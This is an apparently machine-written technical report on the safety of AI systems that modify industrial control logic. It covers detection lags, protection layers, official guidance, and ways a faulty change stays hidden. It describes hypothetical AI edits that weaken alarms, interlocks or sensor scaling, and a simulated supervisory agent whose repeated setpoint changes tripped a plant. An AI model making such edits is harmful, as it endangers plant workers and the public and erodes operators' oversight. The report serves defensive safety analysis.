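# Safety of AI systems that modify industrial control logic: detection lags and intervention points

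## Industrial control logic and the protection around it

Control logic is the set of programs, settings and sequences by which an industrial controller turns sensor readings into commands to valves, pumps and motors. Refineries, waterworks, power stations and food factories run on it. Engineers have mostly written and changed it by hand, but AI systems now do part of that work, and some change the logic while the plant is running. A wrong change can push a plant towards an overflow, a fire or a burst vessel. The outcome then depends largely on the detection lag, which is the time from when a faulty change takes effect to when a person or an automatic monitor recognises the fault, and on the intervention points, which are the stages at which a person or a device can still refuse, stop or reverse the change. Finding those points requires knowing how a controller works and what protection a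 plant already has.

### The scan and the feedback loop

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeats a short routine called a scan. In each scan, it reads its inputs, such as a level transmitter or a limit switch, runs its program on those readings, and sets the outputs that drive the equipment. *Execution rules*, a manual from the controller maker Rockwell Automation, adds five housekeeping steps: exchanging values with other controllers before the program runs, exchanging them again afterward, saving values the PLC has to retain, handling messages, and sleeping until the next cycle is due. According to Instrumentation Tools' *PLC Operation Sequence*, a PLC typically completes 10 to 100 scans a second, so each scan takes between 10 and 100 milliseconds.

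The PLC copies its input values into memory at the start of each scan and the program works from that copy, so a reading that changes mid-scan normally has no effect until the next scan. A watchdog timer shuts the PLC down if the program stops scanning normally, for example because it has hung. It does not detect a program that runs on time but opens the wrong valve.

In a process plant, the program mostly performs feedback control. A sensor measures some property of the process, a controller compares the measurement with a setpoint and calculates a correction, and an actuator such as a valve carries it out. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this loop in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (computers that act on physical equipment).

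Take a water tank with a floor area of 4 square metres and a setpoint of 2.0 metres. Water leaves at 40 litres a second, and the inlet valve admits one litre a second for each per cent it is open, so it sits at 40% and the level stays put. Now the users downstream draw 50 litres a second. The level starts to fall by 2.5 millimetres a second. On each scan the controller calculates the error $e$ (setpoint minus level) and sets the valve opening $u$ to

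$$u(t) = u_0 + K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $u_0$ is the old opening of 40%. With only the middle term, and a gain $K_p$ of 50% per metre, the valve reaches the 50% it needs when the error is 0.2 metres, and the tank settles at 1.8 metres instead of 2.0. The integral term removes that offset: it goes on adding to the opening for as long as any error remains, until the level is back at the setpoint. (Many controllers add a third term that responds to how fast the error is changing.) If the gains are too high for the process, the valve overcorrects and the level swings up and down.

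Loops also sit on top of each other. The level controller may send its result to a second controller as the setpoint for the inlet flow, and a supervisory computer may choose the level setpoint for the whole tank farm. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for such stacked loops. A change at the top therefore reaches the valve through controllers whose programs are unchanged and working as designed.

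### What counts as control logic

Program code is only part of it. For the tank, the control logic includes all of the following.

| Part | In the tank |
|---|---|
| Program code | The instructions that read the level and calculate the valve opening |
| Setpoint | 2.0 m |
| Tuning values | The gains $K_p$ and $K_i$ |
| Sequence | The order of steps at start-up: fill to 1.5 m, start the outlet pump, switch the level loop to automatic |
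| Interlock | The outlet pump may not run below 0.5 m, whatever else the program commands |
| Alarm limits | 1.2 m (low) and 2.5 m (high) |

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also defines software broadly. *Control systems*, its technical guidance for sites with major accident hazards, counts parameter settings as software, along with application programs. Including parameters matters because operators and engineers can alter them from the ordinary operating screens, while rewriting program code usually takes an engineer with a programming workstation. A reviewer who reads only the code will miss a parameter change, such as a high alarm setting raised from 2.5 to 2.95 metres.

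Many controllers have a key switch that can serve as a physical barrier to reprogramming. NIST recommends keeping the key in the "Run" position at all times, on both PLCs and safety systems, except while someone is actively programming them. That rule is hard to follow if an AI may rewrite the program at any hour.

### The layers of protection

Plants have several layers of protection between a disturbance and an accident, so their safety does not rely on the control logic being right. Each layer acts when the one before it has failed.

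The innermost layer is basic control, the loops and sequences just described. It keeps the process within its normal range, and most of the time nothing else has to act. HSE, the regulator, gives it no credit as protection and tells plants to treat a control system failure as part of what starts an accident when they evaluate risk. HSE also doesn't let plants claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. Plants have to support even that figure with operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis or industry data. Logic that an AI has just rewritten has no operating experience, and the hardware's record doesn't cover it.

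The next layer of protection is an alarm, which sounds when the level passes 2.5 metres, and an operator, who is supposed to work out what is wrong and act. HSE assumes that in a well-designed system the operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a plant may be able to claim one in a hundred, but no better. For alarms on which safety depends, HSE also wants a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". An invariant response is hard to write for a plant whose logic keeps changing, because the right response to an alarm depends on what the controller is doing at the time.

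The next layer of protection is the safety instrumented system, which has separate sensors, logic and valves or switches, used only to bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. In the tank, a second level transmitter, wired to its own logic, might close a separate shut-off valve at 2.8 metres. HSE says the system should not reset itself after a trip without good justification, so a person has to check before the plant restarts.

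The last layer is physical. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, and a bund (a wall around a tank) holds what spills. Control Engineering's *How to keep process facilities safe* adds scrubbers, which clean escaping gas, and flares, which burn it off. Changes to control logic can't alter a spring-loaded relief valve or a concrete wall, because neither contains software, but they can create conditions that the valve or wall was not sized for.

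Suppose the tank's inlet valve goes fully open while users draw 50 litres a second, and the level rises by 12.5 millimetres a second. The alarm sounds after 40 seconds, and the safety system trips 24 seconds later. Without the trip, the tank would overflow its 3.0-metre brim 80 seconds after the failure. This is the process safety time, the time from the failure to the hazardous event if no safety function acts. An operator who needs 30 seconds after the alarm to find the right screen cannot act before the trip. Real tanks usually fill more slowly than this one, but some reactors become hazardous faster.

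### Why the layers must be independent

Several layers of protection are safer than one because an accident requires all of them to fail, and if they fail independently, their probabilities of failure multiply. If the control system fails dangerously once in eleven years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the safety system fails on one demand in a hundred (this last figure is assumed), independent failures would make the tank overflow about once in 11,000 years. But if the alarm and the safety system share a level transmitter, and on one demand in a hundred that transmitter is stuck at a normal reading, both layers fail together at least that often, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The tank then overflows about once in 1,100 years or more often. A better alarm or shut-off valve would not help, because both would still depend on the same transmitter.

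HSE therefore asks plants to look for anything the layers share, including sensors, wiring, power supplies, rooms and maintenance procedures, and to separate them or use different technology. It singles out backup controllers of identical design as "extremely vulnerable". Two such controllers protect well against a burnt-out circuit board but provide no protection against a faulty program, because both run it.

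Management can also be a common cause. AIChE (2019), the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes an accident at a plant handling a slurry that tended to solidify unless steam pressure kept it moving. The pressure control was in manual mode so the operator could apply more pressure, and the high-pressure interlock was bypassed. Staff had disabled the relief valves because they had leaked after earlier openings. When part of the site lost power, the pressure rose and caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. The plant had three separate safeguards on paper, but a single habit of switching off whatever interfered with production had removed all of them. No AI was involved, and the software did what people told it to do.

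An AI with write access to a controller could be a new common cause of failure across protection layers. Ordinary alarm limits and many interlocks sit in the same controller as the loop they watch, so one edit can open the valve, raise the alarm limit and delete the interlock. In the tank calculation, an edit that also silences the alarm removes the factor of ten credited to the operator. The safety instrumented system is the remaining protection. NIST notes that engineers historically kept these systems physically separate from the rest of the control system, with no network connection. Some modern products combine control and safety and let the two exchange data. They must still meet the same safety standard, IEC 61511, but the separation now depends on how engineers have configured the product rather than on the lack of a connection.

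AI-made changes can also weaken the outer layers more slowly. HSE warns that a control system must not trigger the protective system more often than its designers expected. If these changes cause ten times as many dangerous control failures, the tank overflows ten times as often, even though every other layer works as before.

### The December 2025 guidance

In its brief guidance on learning systems, HSE says that plants normally use expert systems as aids to the operator, and that using an expert system or any learning system for direct control "should be considered novel" and needs its own risk assessment. The guidance dates from around 2000, when parts of the main functional-safety standard were still drafts.

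A more recent official statement is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven partners: the FBI, the AI security centre of the US National Security Agency, and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is written for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and focuses on machine learning, large language models and AI agents.

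The agencies discuss control logic in section 4.1, on monitoring and oversight. They say a plant can feed the output of passive systems, which only make recommendations, into its existing procedure for managing changes. They advise caution with active systems, which influence control directly, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where an AI is actively updating control logic, they name three remedies: safety thresholds, the output of alternative sensors, and state changes that add points at which a human can intervene.

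The agencies give no examples of their three remedies, so the ones here are interpretations. For the tank, a safety threshold could be a level above which the plant stops accepting the AI's commands. An alternative sensor could be a second level transmitter that the AI neither reads nor controls. A state change could be the switch from filling to normal running, where the sequence waits until an operator has approved the new logic. The agencies join the remedies with "or", so a plant that adopted just one could claim to have followed the advice. The grammar also leaves it unclear whether all three remedies are meant to bring in a human or only the state changes.

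The passage also contains no numbers or designs. An engineer applying it to the tank would still have to decide how far below the brim to set the threshold, how much the two transmitters may disagree, how long the sequence should wait and what happens if nobody answers. Both worked examples from CISA and its partners concern predictive maintenance, in which an AI forecasts when equipment will fail. In the monitoring example, the AI has read-only access to plant data, which is very different from being able to rewrite control logic.

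The agencies are firmer elsewhere in the document. They tell operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems, and to ensure that any process an AI helps run can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments.

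According to its disclaimer, the document imposes no requirements and does not override existing legal duties. BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and a group of unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations contributed. BP is the only named contributor that runs process plants. The other named companies sell networking or security products, and no maker of PLCs or safety instrumented systems is named. This may partly explain why the advice on network architecture is much more concrete than the advice on control logic.

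Official work since then has not filled the gap. In April 2026 Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* that NIST would develop a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, including control systems. Their two-page note sets out a plan but contains no limits or designs, and they ask operators to send in, among other things, examples of where practical guidance is missing. In May 2026 CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released guidance on adopting AI agents, but it deals with agents in general.

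## How AI systems come to change control logic

An AI can affect a plant's control logic in four main ways. A coding assistant writes programs that an engineer then installs. A deployment tool also compiles the program into a form the PLC can run and loads it. A supervisory agent changes the setpoints or operating mode of a running plant without changing the program. A learned controller takes over a control loop and behaves according to its training instead of a formula that an engineer chose.

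| | What the AI can alter | How often | Record left | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Code and settings in the project file | When an engineer installs a new version | Old and new program, which a reviewer can compare | On sale and in use |
| Deploying tool | Code and settings in the PLC itself | Potentially many times a day | The same, if the tool saves every version it loads | Shown on a laboratory machine; vendors are moving towards it |
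| Supervisory agent | Setpoints and operating modes | At any time while the plant runs | Logged values, but no change in the program | Prototypes and trade-fair demonstrations |
| Learned controller | Valve positions, directly | Continuously, and its own parameters at each retraining | Logged valve positions and a file of trained parameters | Routine use at one chemical plant, under evaluation at a gas plant |

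A coding assistant is a passive system in the terms of the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, while supervisory agents and learned controllers are active. A deploying tool would be active if it can load a program without a person's approval, and passive otherwise.

### Coding assistants

Engineers write PLC programs in an engineering tool, a desktop application that holds the code, the device settings and the operator screens. Most commercial AI assistants work inside such a tool. Siemens put one on general sale in April 2026. According to its product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, the assistant writes or adapts code, generates tests, fixes compile errors and sets the parameters of motor drives. It can also edit a property across many parts of a program at once, so a single request may change more settings than a reviewer expects. The page lists no function for loading the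 result into a controller, which leaves that step to the engineer.

The product moved quickly from trial to sale. In November 2025, Siemens (2025) was still extending a similar assistant, Engineering Copilot TIA, to more pilot customers. The number of plants that have adopted the new agent is less clear. In May 2026, Siemens' *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) described the pilot as covering "over 100 companies across 19 countries". A later Siemens press release gives the same figures for companies using the product, so they don't measure uptake since the launch. Siemens also claims that the agent works two to five times faster than manual methods and improves "solution quality" by 80% (or "up to" 80%, depending on the page), but doesn't explain how it measured quality.

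Other vendors sell or describe similar assistants. Beckhoff's *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering* promises that engineers review and approve every result before it takes effect. The white paper *AI Meets IEC 61131-3* from CODESYS, whose programming software many PLC makers use, describes an interface through which general-purpose language models can read PLC projects and generate code in them. The interface uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models operate other software, so the model can come from a company with no expertise in industrial control.

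ABB, a large maker of control systems for process plants, has published measurements of software that generates control logic from a control narrative, the prose document in which a plant's designers describe how it should behave (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025, *Spec2Control*). In the paper's running example, a fertiliser plant, acid may flow into a reactor only while the level is between 20% and 90%. A language model selects from a library of pre-tested function blocks, such as a level input or a feedback controller, then connects the blocks, sets the alarm limits and adds the interlocks. Ordinary code turns the result into a diagram, which an engineer can correct and test before deploying the logic.

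Koziolek and colleagues ran the software with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 65 sections from 10 narratives. Customers' documents are confidential, so they had an AI write the narratives from textbooks and plant diagrams, and experienced engineers checked them. The software chose the right control strategy every time and made 98.6% of the strategy's connections correctly. That score covers only about three connections per section, while some of the diagrams have more than 60. The researchers left out the "glue logic", meaning the timers, arithmetic and AND/OR conditions between the blocks, because engineers can write it in many valid ways. Interlocks depend heavily on this logic. The model sometimes omitted safety features that the researchers' simplified block library supported poorly. The model also got 5 of 173 alarm settings wrong, either missing a value or making one up.

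The estimated saving in labour is 94% to 96%. This excludes the time an engineer needs to check that the diagram does the right thing, on the grounds that someone has to do that anyway. Per section, the estimates are a median of 43 minutes for checking, 86 to 128 minutes for drawing the diagram by hand, and 5 minutes for fixing the software's formal errors. If checking is included in both the manual and AI-assisted totals, the saving falls to between 63% and 72%, and checking makes up about nine tenths of the remaining work. GPT-5 got through a whole narrative in about an hour, but an engineer would need four or five hours to check its six or seven sections, so a plant that wanted the tool's full speed would have to cut the checking.

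ABB has tried the software on commercial projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt factory, and in October 2025 it was turning the prototype into a product. At that stage the prototype could not merge new logic into an existing program or write start-up sequences, so it was better suited to building a new plant's logic than to changing a running plant's. Automation World's *Using AI In Large-Scale Control System Migrations* (2026) reports that integrators also use AI for the repetitive parts of moving old plants to new control systems, with engineers responsible for validation.

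### Deploying tools

In October 2026 two researchers at Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, a German applied research institute, described an assistant that goes all the way to the controller. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, gave it four levels of access:

1. Advise: the assistant answers questions in text and can't call any tools.
2. Write: it displays code in the chat when the engineer asks for it.
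3. Compile: the engineer triggers a compilation server, which returns any errors.
4. Deploy: the engineer explicitly confirms, and the program goes into the PLC.

The researchers call the assistant "plant-aware" because the engineer first gives it the plant's list of inputs and outputs, the signal names, the hardware layout and the existing programs, which it searches whenever it writes code. For the demonstration, the researchers also had to explain in words where the parts magazines were and which way the conveyor belt ran, since neither the lists nor the names contained that information. If an engineer describes the layout wrongly, the assistant may write a program that compiles without errors but moves the wrong part.

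The demonstration plant is a sorting machine that pushes chrome, red and black metal discs onto a belt, adds inserts to some and sorts them into three boxes. In the sample dialogue, the engineer asks for a particular sequence of discs, has the code compiled and loads it into the machine's Mitsubishi PLC. During loading, the engineer chooses to delete the latched values, which are the ones a PLC keeps through a restart. On a sorting machine this probably wastes a few discs. In the water tank, the deleted values could include the integral term, which holds the inlet valve at 50% while users draw 50 litres a second. Without it, even if the new program were correct, the valve would drop back to 40% and the level would fall until the controller had built the term up again.

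Kersting and Benndorf plan to evaluate the assistant quantitatively but have not yet done so. They also want to feed live signals from the PLC back to it and extend it to several controllers at once. The assistant could then use feedback from its last program to propose the next one, which would make changes much more frequent even with an engineer confirming each one.

Kersting and Benndorf list Spec2Control and Siemens' Engineering Copilot among the tools that deploy control logic, but in ABB's own description of Spec2Control, the engineer tests and deploys it. For safety, it matters most whether the AI is technically able to start a download to the controller, because a rule that it should wait for the engineer is only as reliable as the software enforcing it.

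*Bosch Rexroth* (2026), an article on the German trade site ingenieur.de, reports that the machinery company's new agent, iXi, writes PLC code and configures inputs and outputs inside the engineering tools. Through MCP it can also reach the controller's operating system, the apps running there and the layer through which they exchange data. In the company's example, an engineer supplies a sketch of a three-axis handling machine and describes a task in plain language, and the agent sets up the axes and writes the motion program. Bosch Rexroth says that the user can follow what the agent does at all times and that the agent respects the permissions of whoever has logged in. These permissions limit what the agent can reach, but an engineer with broad rights passes them on to the agent. Unless the system marks the agent's actions separately, a log of user names would attribute the AI's changes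 to the engineer.

### Supervisory agents

A supervisory agent works one level above the control program, choosing setpoints as an operator or an optimisation program normally would. It needs only permission to write values that the control program already accepts, not access to the program itself.

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a research system built at Imperial College London. One language-model agent monitors the sensor readings. When they leave their permitted range, it calls a second agent, which proposes a setpoint change or a move to another operating state. In a tank, for example, this could be a move from normal running to draining. A simulation and a validator check each proposal before it takes effect, and after too many rejections a conservative fallback or a human operator takes over.

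The researchers tested the planning part on randomly generated diagrams of operating states and the control part on a small laboratory kit with two heaters. Neither test involved a production plant. In the heater test, the language model set the heating power itself and performed about as well as a conventional feedback controller, so the same design can also serve as the controller in a control loop.

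*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes prototypes from the University of Stuttgart that connect language models to production equipment through a digital twin, a software representation that stays in step with the real machines. The model reads the state of the equipment from the twin and acts by calling functions that the twin provides. Xia concludes that these systems depend on an accurate twin and that people still have to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

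For the Hannover trade fair in April 2026, Beckhoff prepared a modular robot that takes spoken commands. According to World of Industries, an AI agent translates the speech into machine commands and plans the robot's path. The selling point is that people without programming knowledge can carry out complex automation tasks, but they are also poorly placed to notice when the agent has planned a bad path.

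Survey figures can make supervisory agents look more common than this. MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), which is sponsored content produced with the industrial software company AVEVA, cites a survey in which 66% of manufacturers use or plan to use agentic AI. The figure combines current and planned use, and "agentic AI in their operations" could mean anything from drafting maintenance orders to moving setpoints. In the same piece, AVEVA's chief product officer, Rob McGreevy, says he expects AI to work mostly in an advisory role for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, highly repetitive tasks.

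### Learned controllers in live plants

Learned controllers have been running real process equipment since at least 2022, longer than any of the language-model agents above. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to collect a higher score. The ordinary level controller in the tank calculates the valve opening from an error and two gains. A learned controller replaces that formula with

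$$u_t = \pi_\theta(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the set of current measurements, $u_t$ is the valve opening, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the function $\pi$, often a large number of them. Training looks for the $\theta$ that gives the highest expected total of a reward $r_t$ over time. For the tank, the reward might be

$$r_t = -|e_t| - c\,|u_t - u_{t-1}|$$

which penalises both the level error $e_t$ and valve movement. The weight $c$ sets how much movement counts. If an engineer raises $c$ and retrains the controller, it will tend to move the valve less and let the level wander further from the setpoint.

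The best-documented case is an ENEOS Materials distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves control the liquid level and the use of waste heat and steam. Conventional automation had not handled them well, partly because the weather affected the process, so operators adjusted them by hand. Yokogawa, which makes control systems, and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP, and ENEOS Materials agreed to try it on those two valves.

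Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the plant introduced the AI in stages. FKDPP first trained on a simulator of the plant. It then proposed valve positions, which operators typed into the control system themselves. After that, it controlled the valves directly for 35 days in January and February 2022. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023, after almost a year of operation, Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials announced that the plant had formally adopted the AI. They claimed a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control and reported no problems. Yokogawa says the AI remains in routine use.

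In an interview on the same Yokogawa page, plant staff say that the AI keeps the column's level within 5% of its target and that the plant kept its safety instrumentation. One said they had "no worries at all" because staff can stop the AI and return to normal operation of the control system. But before the AI, normal operation meant adjusting these two valves by hand, and one employee says a human can't operate both at the same time. The fallback therefore depends on operators maintaining a skill they now rarely practise.

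According to the interview, operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The AI turned out to be working properly. An operator watching a faulty controller might have made the same call, though, and the fault would have continued while they waited for an answer.

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a second, larger deployment, in which several FKDPP agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses a chemical called amine to strip carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and integrated them with its existing control system to use the plant's safety functions. It reported initial savings of 10% to 15% in amine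 and steam and about 5% in power, and said a detailed evaluation was still under way.

All the published results from both plants come from the companies that sell or use the AI. They are decent evidence that a learned controller can run a limited part of a plant for a long time, but weaker evidence about faults, since neither company has much reason to publicise the days when someone had to switch the AI off.

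### What a reviewer can see afterwards

Coding assistants and deploying tools leave a reviewable change in the program if the plant keeps the old version. If an AI deletes the tank's low-level interlock, comparing the two versions shows the missing lines. The plant has to save the programs themselves, because the request to the AI isn't enough to reproduce them. Koziolek and colleagues noticed small differences in the glue logic when they ran the same model more than once.

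A supervisory agent can alter the plant's behaviour without changing the PLC program. If it raises the tank's setpoint from 2.0 to 2.4 metres, the level sits 10 centimetres below the high alarm instead of 50. HSE would count the new setpoint as a software change, and a plant that logs setpoints can find it. To learn why the agent chose 2.4, a reviewer also needs the readings the agent had, the version of the language model, and the prompt, which is the written instructions that tell the model how to behave. In Xia's design, a text template defines what the agent does. Editing a sentence in it changes how the plant runs, but a comparison of PLC programs would not reveal the edit.

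Learned controllers are harder still to review. Retraining may leave the program, the setpoint and the alarm limits unchanged and alter only the parameters in $\theta$. Reviewers can confirm that the parameters changed by comparing the two versions, but they can learn little from this about how the valve will now respond to a sudden rise in demand. The reward function is easier to read, so it belongs in the record too, along with the simulator used for training. Even then, someone has to run the old and new controllers on the same situations to see where they behave differently.

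The public record doesn't show whether the AI controller that ran the Yokkaichi column for the year from April 2022 was the one that operators had watched for 35 days. In their March 2023 announcement, Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials cited as a strength that the same AI model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa later wrote that a new version of the model went into operation after the shutdown, in April 2022. Both statements could be true if the companies were referring to different shutdowns or using "model" in different senses.

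## How a faulty change grows while the plant looks normal

A plant can record every change accurately and still run faulty control logic for weeks, because people rarely check the record until something looks wrong. A fault can stay hidden in at least six ways, and several can apply to the same change. Feedback may compensate for the fault, the faulty code may rarely run, or the change may have weakened an alarm. The display and the AI may rely on the same wrong reading, many small changes may add up, or the process may gradually stop matching the AI's model of it.

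### Feedback moves the problem to the valve

A feedback controller works against anything that pushes the measured value off its setpoint, including the effects of faulty logic elsewhere in the plant. Suppose users of the water tank draw 55 litres a second, so the inlet valve sits at 55%. An AI then rewrites the logic for the tank's drain valve, and an error makes that valve creep open, so that the tank loses another 2 litres a second each day. The level controller opens the inlet valve by 2 percentage points a day to match, and the valve is fully open after

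$$t = \frac{100 - 55}{2} = 22.5 \text{ days}$$

Until then the level hardly moves. The integral term needs a small, constant error to keep growing by 2 points a day, equal to the valve's rate of opening divided by the integral gain:

$$e = \frac{\dot{u}}{K_i}$$

Two percentage points a day is 0.000023 percentage points a second. At that rate, with an assumed but reasonable $K_i$ for this tank of 0.1% per second for each metre of error, the level sits about a quarter of a millimetre below its setpoint, which nobody would notice on a screen.

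Once the valve is fully open, the controller can't add any more water. If the drain keeps opening at the same rate, the level falls to the low alarm at 1.2 metres about 4.6 hours later. The interlock stops the outlet pump 1.7 hours after that, when the level reaches 0.5 metres. The fault is more than three weeks old by then, but an operator who watches only the level gets less than two hours' warning before the pump stops.

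The tank has also been losing spare inflow capacity the whole time. If demand had jumped by 10 litres a second on the first day, the valve would have opened to 65% and the level would have recovered. On day 20 the valve is already 95% open, so the same jump leaves the tank 5 litres a second short and the low alarm sounds in under 11 minutes. The operator will probably blame the jump in demand.

Feedback weakens the effect of a fault, which makes the fault harder to detect. Control engineers know this well, and *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes it in tests on a helicopter's controller. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) gives figures from a simulated chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column. Warming the column's cooling water by 3 degrees moved the pressure by at most 0.011 bar, about 3% of the way to its trip limit.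 But the cooling valve went from about 60% to 69% open, which used up more than a fifth of its remaining travel.

*Fault Detection and Identification Using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sun, Paiva and colleagues, 2019) describes "back-to-control" faults, in which the measurements return to normal but some valves or other inputs stay outside their usual range. The paper uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test. One of its faults is a sudden change in the temperature of the cooling water. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) reports that the control loops bring the separator temperature back to normal in about ten hours. An operator who starts a shift after that sees a normal separator temperature, although the cooling water has not recovered.

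Monitoring the valves as well as the measurements helps, but it raises the question of when to sound an alarm. Sun and colleagues argue that a monitor should ideally not alert operators to disturbances that the control system can absorb, because needless alerts distract them and erode their trust. The creeping drain valve looks like one of those disturbances for its first few days. An inlet valve at 59% is normal in a tank where demand varies, and only its steady climb reveals the fault.

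Feedback can also hide a loss of stability, which the valve's average position doesn't reveal. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) damaged the propeller blades of small drones in stages. With 10% damage, their autonomous drone flew almost the same path as an undamaged one. At 15% it occasionally lost control in demanding flights, and near 30% it did so consistently. The paper lists software upgrades, wear and damage among the changes whose effect on stability can go unnoticed until control suddenly fails. An AI that gradually raised the tank controller's gain could likewise reduce stability while the level stayed flat, until a larger disturbance set it swinging. The drone results apply only loosely to process plants, which respond far more slowly.

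### Code that rarely runs

PLC programs contain branches for unusual states, such as start-up, a failed sensor or a switch to a spare pump. Suppose the tank's program holds the inlet valve at its last position when the level transmitter fails, and an AI tidying the code replaces the hold with a fixed opening of 100%. At 20 scans a second, the PLC runs the program about 630 million times a year without reaching that line. When the transmitter fails, the valve opens fully, and the tank can go from its setpoint to the brim in 80 seconds while users draw 50 litres a second. The ordinary high alarm depends on the same transmitter, so it may not sound.

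The detection lag for this fault could be a year if measured from the day the AI's code went into the PLC, but less than a minute if measured from the first time the faulty branch ran. Testing could have found the error at any time during that year, but an operator has only the last minute to respond to it.

A faulty edit to a spare pump's start logic would also have no visible effect until the main pump failed. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, losing the pump that returns condensed liquid to the column stops production 6.9 minutes later unless someone starts the spare.

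A long trouble-free run therefore provides little evidence about rare states. The 35-day trial at Yokkaichi, for example, tested start-ups or sensor failures only insofar as they occurred during it. An AI may also perform worst in these states. CISA and its partners warn that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in data, so a learned controller may have trained on few examples of them.

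### Alarms that no longer sound

An AI may have a good reason to raise alarm limits, such as an engineer asking for fewer alarms after operators complain that they sound too often. If it raises the tank's high alarm from 2.5 to 2.95 metres, normal operation looks exactly as before. But when the inlet valve sticks open and the level rises by 12.5 millimetres a second, the alarm sounds after 76 seconds instead of 40. That is 12 seconds after the safety system should have tripped and 4 seconds before the tank overflows.

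A change can disable an alarm without altering its limit, so a reviewer who checks only the limits would miss it. Many alarms have hysteresis, a gap between the value that triggers them and the value that clears them, which keeps them from flickering on and off. Under the usual rule, which Vyas and Mercangöz use, an alarm with limit $L$ and hysteresis $h$ starts when the measurement reaches $L$ and clears only when it falls below $L - h$. If the tank's alarm has a limit of 2.5 metres and a hysteresis of 0.1, it clears below 2.4 metres. Suppose an AI raises the hysteresis to 0.6 to stop the flickering. The alarm now clears only below 1.9 metres, but the controller holds the level at 2.0, so after the first high level the alarm stays on indefinitely. The operator acknowledges it, and the next time the level passes 2.5 metres, no new alarm sounds because the old one never cleared.

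CISA and its partners name "safety-process bypasses" as a significant risk of putting AI into these systems but don't describe one. Either edit to the tank's alarm would be an example, since it would weaken a safeguard without changing the safety instrumented system.

### One wrong reading for everyone

The tank's level transmitter sends an electrical signal that represents 0 to 3.0 metres, and a line of code in the PLC converts it into a level. Suppose an AI edits that line so that the full signal means 2.5 metres. The PLC now calculates five sixths of the true level, and everything that uses the figure is wrong by the same proportion. The controller holds the reading at 2.0 metres, but the true level is 2.4 metres. The high alarm still sounds at a reading of 2.5 metres, when the true level is 3.0 metres and the tank is full.

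An alert operator might notice the reading dip to 1.67 metres just after the edit and climb back to 2.0 metres within minutes, but this looks like a small disturbance that the controller has corrected. An AI that checks its own edit by reading the level afterwards also sees 2.0 metres. According to CISA and its partners, operators who depend too heavily on an AI can miss safety information when the AI misses it, and here the same level reading misleads both.

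The algebra is the same for a faulty sensor. If the measured value is the true value $y$ plus an error $f$, and the controller brings the measurement to the setpoint $y^*$, the true value ends up at

$$y = y^* - f$$

*Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes the problem in a machine that makes hydrogen from water. Unless the control design accounts for the sensor fault, the measured current reaches its setpoint but the true current does not.

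In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a sensor reads 1.2 bar too low on a reactor that should run at 3.0 bar. The controller closes the vent to bring the reading back to 3.0, which would take the true pressure to 4.2 bar. An interlock stops the heating and opens the vents when the true pressure reaches 4.0 bar. This works because the simulator gives its interlocks the true pressure, but a real plant would need a separate, working sensor. With nobody intervening, a high liquid level at the bottom of the distillation column tripped the plant 187.5 minutes after the fault began. An operator looking for the cause would therefore have started with the wrong equipment.

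### Small changes that add up

A reviewer would probably question a jump in the tank's setpoint from 2.0 to 2.4 metres. Eight weekly increases of 5 centimetres reach the same level, and each may come with a sensible reason. If the plant requires no approval for changes of up to 5 centimetres, all eight can go through without review.

Vyas and Mercangöz saw a faster version of this in a test with GPT-5 nano, a small language model from OpenAI, as supervisory agent. The reactor's hydrogen vent was gradually losing capacity, and the agent could act every five minutes while the fault persisted. It repeatedly cut throughput and changed the pressure setpoint, using only commands it had permission to give. The researchers had scheduled the vent to recover at about minute 188, and it did. The plant still stopped at about minute 237, because the agent's changes had upset the balance between the reactor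 and the column, and a drum downstream had run low. In another run, a second call to the same model reviewed each proposal before it took effect, but the plant stopped at about minute 246. The researchers ran each combination once, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen.

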